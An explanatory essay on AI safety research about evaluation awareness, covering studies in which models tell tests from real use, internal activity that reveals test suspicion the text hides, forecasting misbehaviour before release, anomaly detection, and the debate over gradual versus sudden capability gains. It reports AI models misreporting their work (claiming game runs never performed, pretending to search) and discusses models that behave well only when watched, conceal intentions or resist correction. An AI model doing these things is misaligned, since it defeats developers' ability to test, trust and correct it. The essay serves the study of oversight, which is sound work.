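The gap between testing and use matters more if the AI can tell which one it is in. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 83%, compared with 92% for a simple human baseline. On transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, the best AUROC was 95%.

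Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions, chosen to suit that model, about each transcript and used the share of "test" answers as the score. AUROC ranged from 76% to 89%, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Every model rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those written by other models, which is a source of error because the choice of transcripts can change the ranking.

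The difference is larger for the tests that developers run. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts in separate sessions. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Image detectors can likewise separate two collections by sharpness without identifying what the pictures show. High accuracy here is therefore weak evidence that a model could recognise a real opportunity to do great harm.

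Even superficial recognition can make a test's results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate.

It is less clear whether models behave this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened models' internal sense of being tested, and the effects on safety varied between models in size and even direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. Developers still take the risk seriously. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic decided not to publish full results from three extreme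 scenarios, including one about blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that they looked like tests.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem, but perhaps not for the tasks where the worst failures could occur. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that nobody yet uses models for many of these tasks. A model with this information could infer that it is probably being tested whenever it is given one.

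### Why a model's recognition does not warn its developers

A model's internal activity can reflect a change in its situation that its text doesn't mention. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to separate tests from real use, although nobody had trained the model to make the distinction. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises figures from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Across a large set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity clearly indicated suspicion of a test in 6.8% of its turns, but its text mentioned this in only 0.3%, so developers who read only the text would have missed more than nine in ten of these cases.

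Developers could train a model to report when conditions seem new, but they would need training examples with known right answers, and those come from before the change. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether models answer honestly when asked about tests. If a model had goals that its developers would want to correct, reporting the change would work against those goals, whereas admitting that it doesn't know someone's birthday would not.

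Models can also mistake real use for a test. At the rate Williams and colleagues measured, GPT-5.2 would label about 54,000 of every million real conversations as tests. A model that is careless in tests would also be careless in those conversations. Anthropic now measures how often its models take seriously harmful actions after concluding that a setting isn't real. Mythos 5.1 took such actions significantly less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5.

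### Gradual progress

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, rejects the sharp line between Before and After. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he argues that abilities grow continuously and that developers deploy each generation of models in the real world. If an AI tends to act covertly or resist correction, that tendency should cause visible and increasingly large failures long before any model could take over. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, Bob would first be a real mayor, then run a province. Barak thinks disaster is still possible, but only after people have missed many chances to prevent it.

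The pace of progress gives some support to this. Barak cites a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete roughly quadruples every year. At that rate, a developer who tests a new model every three months would see that length grow by a factor of only about 1.4 between tests.

Williams and colleagues provide direct evidence that conversations with one generation of models can help predict how the next will behave. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rate after release. Across four releases of GPT-5 models, the method predicted the direction of change in 84% of cases where the rate had changed by at least half. Its worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. It predicted 1.7 cases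 per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Because the conversations were real, GPT-5.2 flagged a possible test about as rarely as in ordinary use. But the method only covers situations that users have already produced. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues also warn that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden expansion in models' capabilities, the change that worries the pessimists.

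A commenter on Barak's essay objects that gradual change doesn't remove the gap, because however small the steps, developers must still generalise from failures they can study to failures that would kill them. Another commenter answers that two situations can differ and still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The disagreement depends on whether dangerous tendencies appear early. Suppose models can reliably hide their intentions at one level of ability but could take over only at a much higher one. Developers could then study the problem only in models below the first level, and would have to trust that those lessons still held all the way up to the second.

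*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* connects part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomously AI systems will operate and how closely people will supervise them. The failures so far fit Barak's account, since Anthropic found the password guessing during training and OpenAI can now detect the calculator habit before release. Neither model was trying to conceal a long-term plan, so these successes are weak evidence that developers would catch a model that was.

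### Caution by default

An AI that is cautious by default wouldn't need to recognise that its situation had changed. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by its worst plausible outcome, therefore addresses the pessimists' argument more directly than detecting unfamiliar inputs does.

The guarantee holds only if the agent is actually built to calculate in that way. Developers of language models instead use examples and rewards to train for caution, so caution becomes another learned behaviour that has to carry over to new conditions. Soares's imaginary team used the same approach in its training on being switched off. Anthropic measured an encouraging improvement in Mythos 5.1, but that result also comes from tests.

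### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

Another proposal, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to look for outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. Developers collect outputs they trust and characterise the internal activity that normally produces them. They then flag a new output if different activity produced it, even when the input and the output both look ordinary.

Suppose a coding assistant reports that its program works. Normally the report depends on the results of running the program. If it ever depends on something else, the detector should raise an alarm. Anthropic describes a similar real case, in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that its new strategy for a computer game won "in my runs", although it had never run the game. Anthropic used a second network to translate the model's internal activity into words. According to the translation, the model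 had invented the experiment. The user's request was ordinary, so an input detector would have found nothing unusual.

Anthropic found the case among transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the case doesn't show how often the method would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors more systematically, using models trained to answer differently in certain contexts. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. In the runway experiment, heavy noise made the monitor of internal activity miss nearly every error.

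Unusual reasons also aren't always bad, since a model may need a new line of reasoning to solve a new problem well. Yudkowsky warns against using such a detector in training, because penalising the thoughts it flags would favour both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

### What would settle the dispute

Developers could publish forecasts before each release, as Williams and colleagues propose, and include the cases where a model gains new tools or much greater abilities. It would support Barak's view if the forecasts stayed accurate across those changes, and the pessimists' view if they failed mainly there.

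In a second experiment, one team would train a model to behave differently in certain situations, and another team would search for the change without knowing what it was or what triggered it. The change could be harmless. Researchers have already trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in real use. Repeating the experiment with more capable models would show whether methods developed on one generation still work on the next. The experiment would only imitate the real problem, because the researchers would have trained the change into the model themselves.

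The two sides disagree about how much such results should count. One commenter on Barak's essay would be partly reassured if current models almost never failed the safety tests within their abilities. Soares wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. But he conceded that he expects little new warning evidence, so people who are sceptical now may stay sceptical until it is too late. No safe experiment can compare an AI that couldn't take over with one that could. The best available evidence about that difference would be a theory that explains how AI systems change as they become more capable and has correctly predicted earlier, safer changes.
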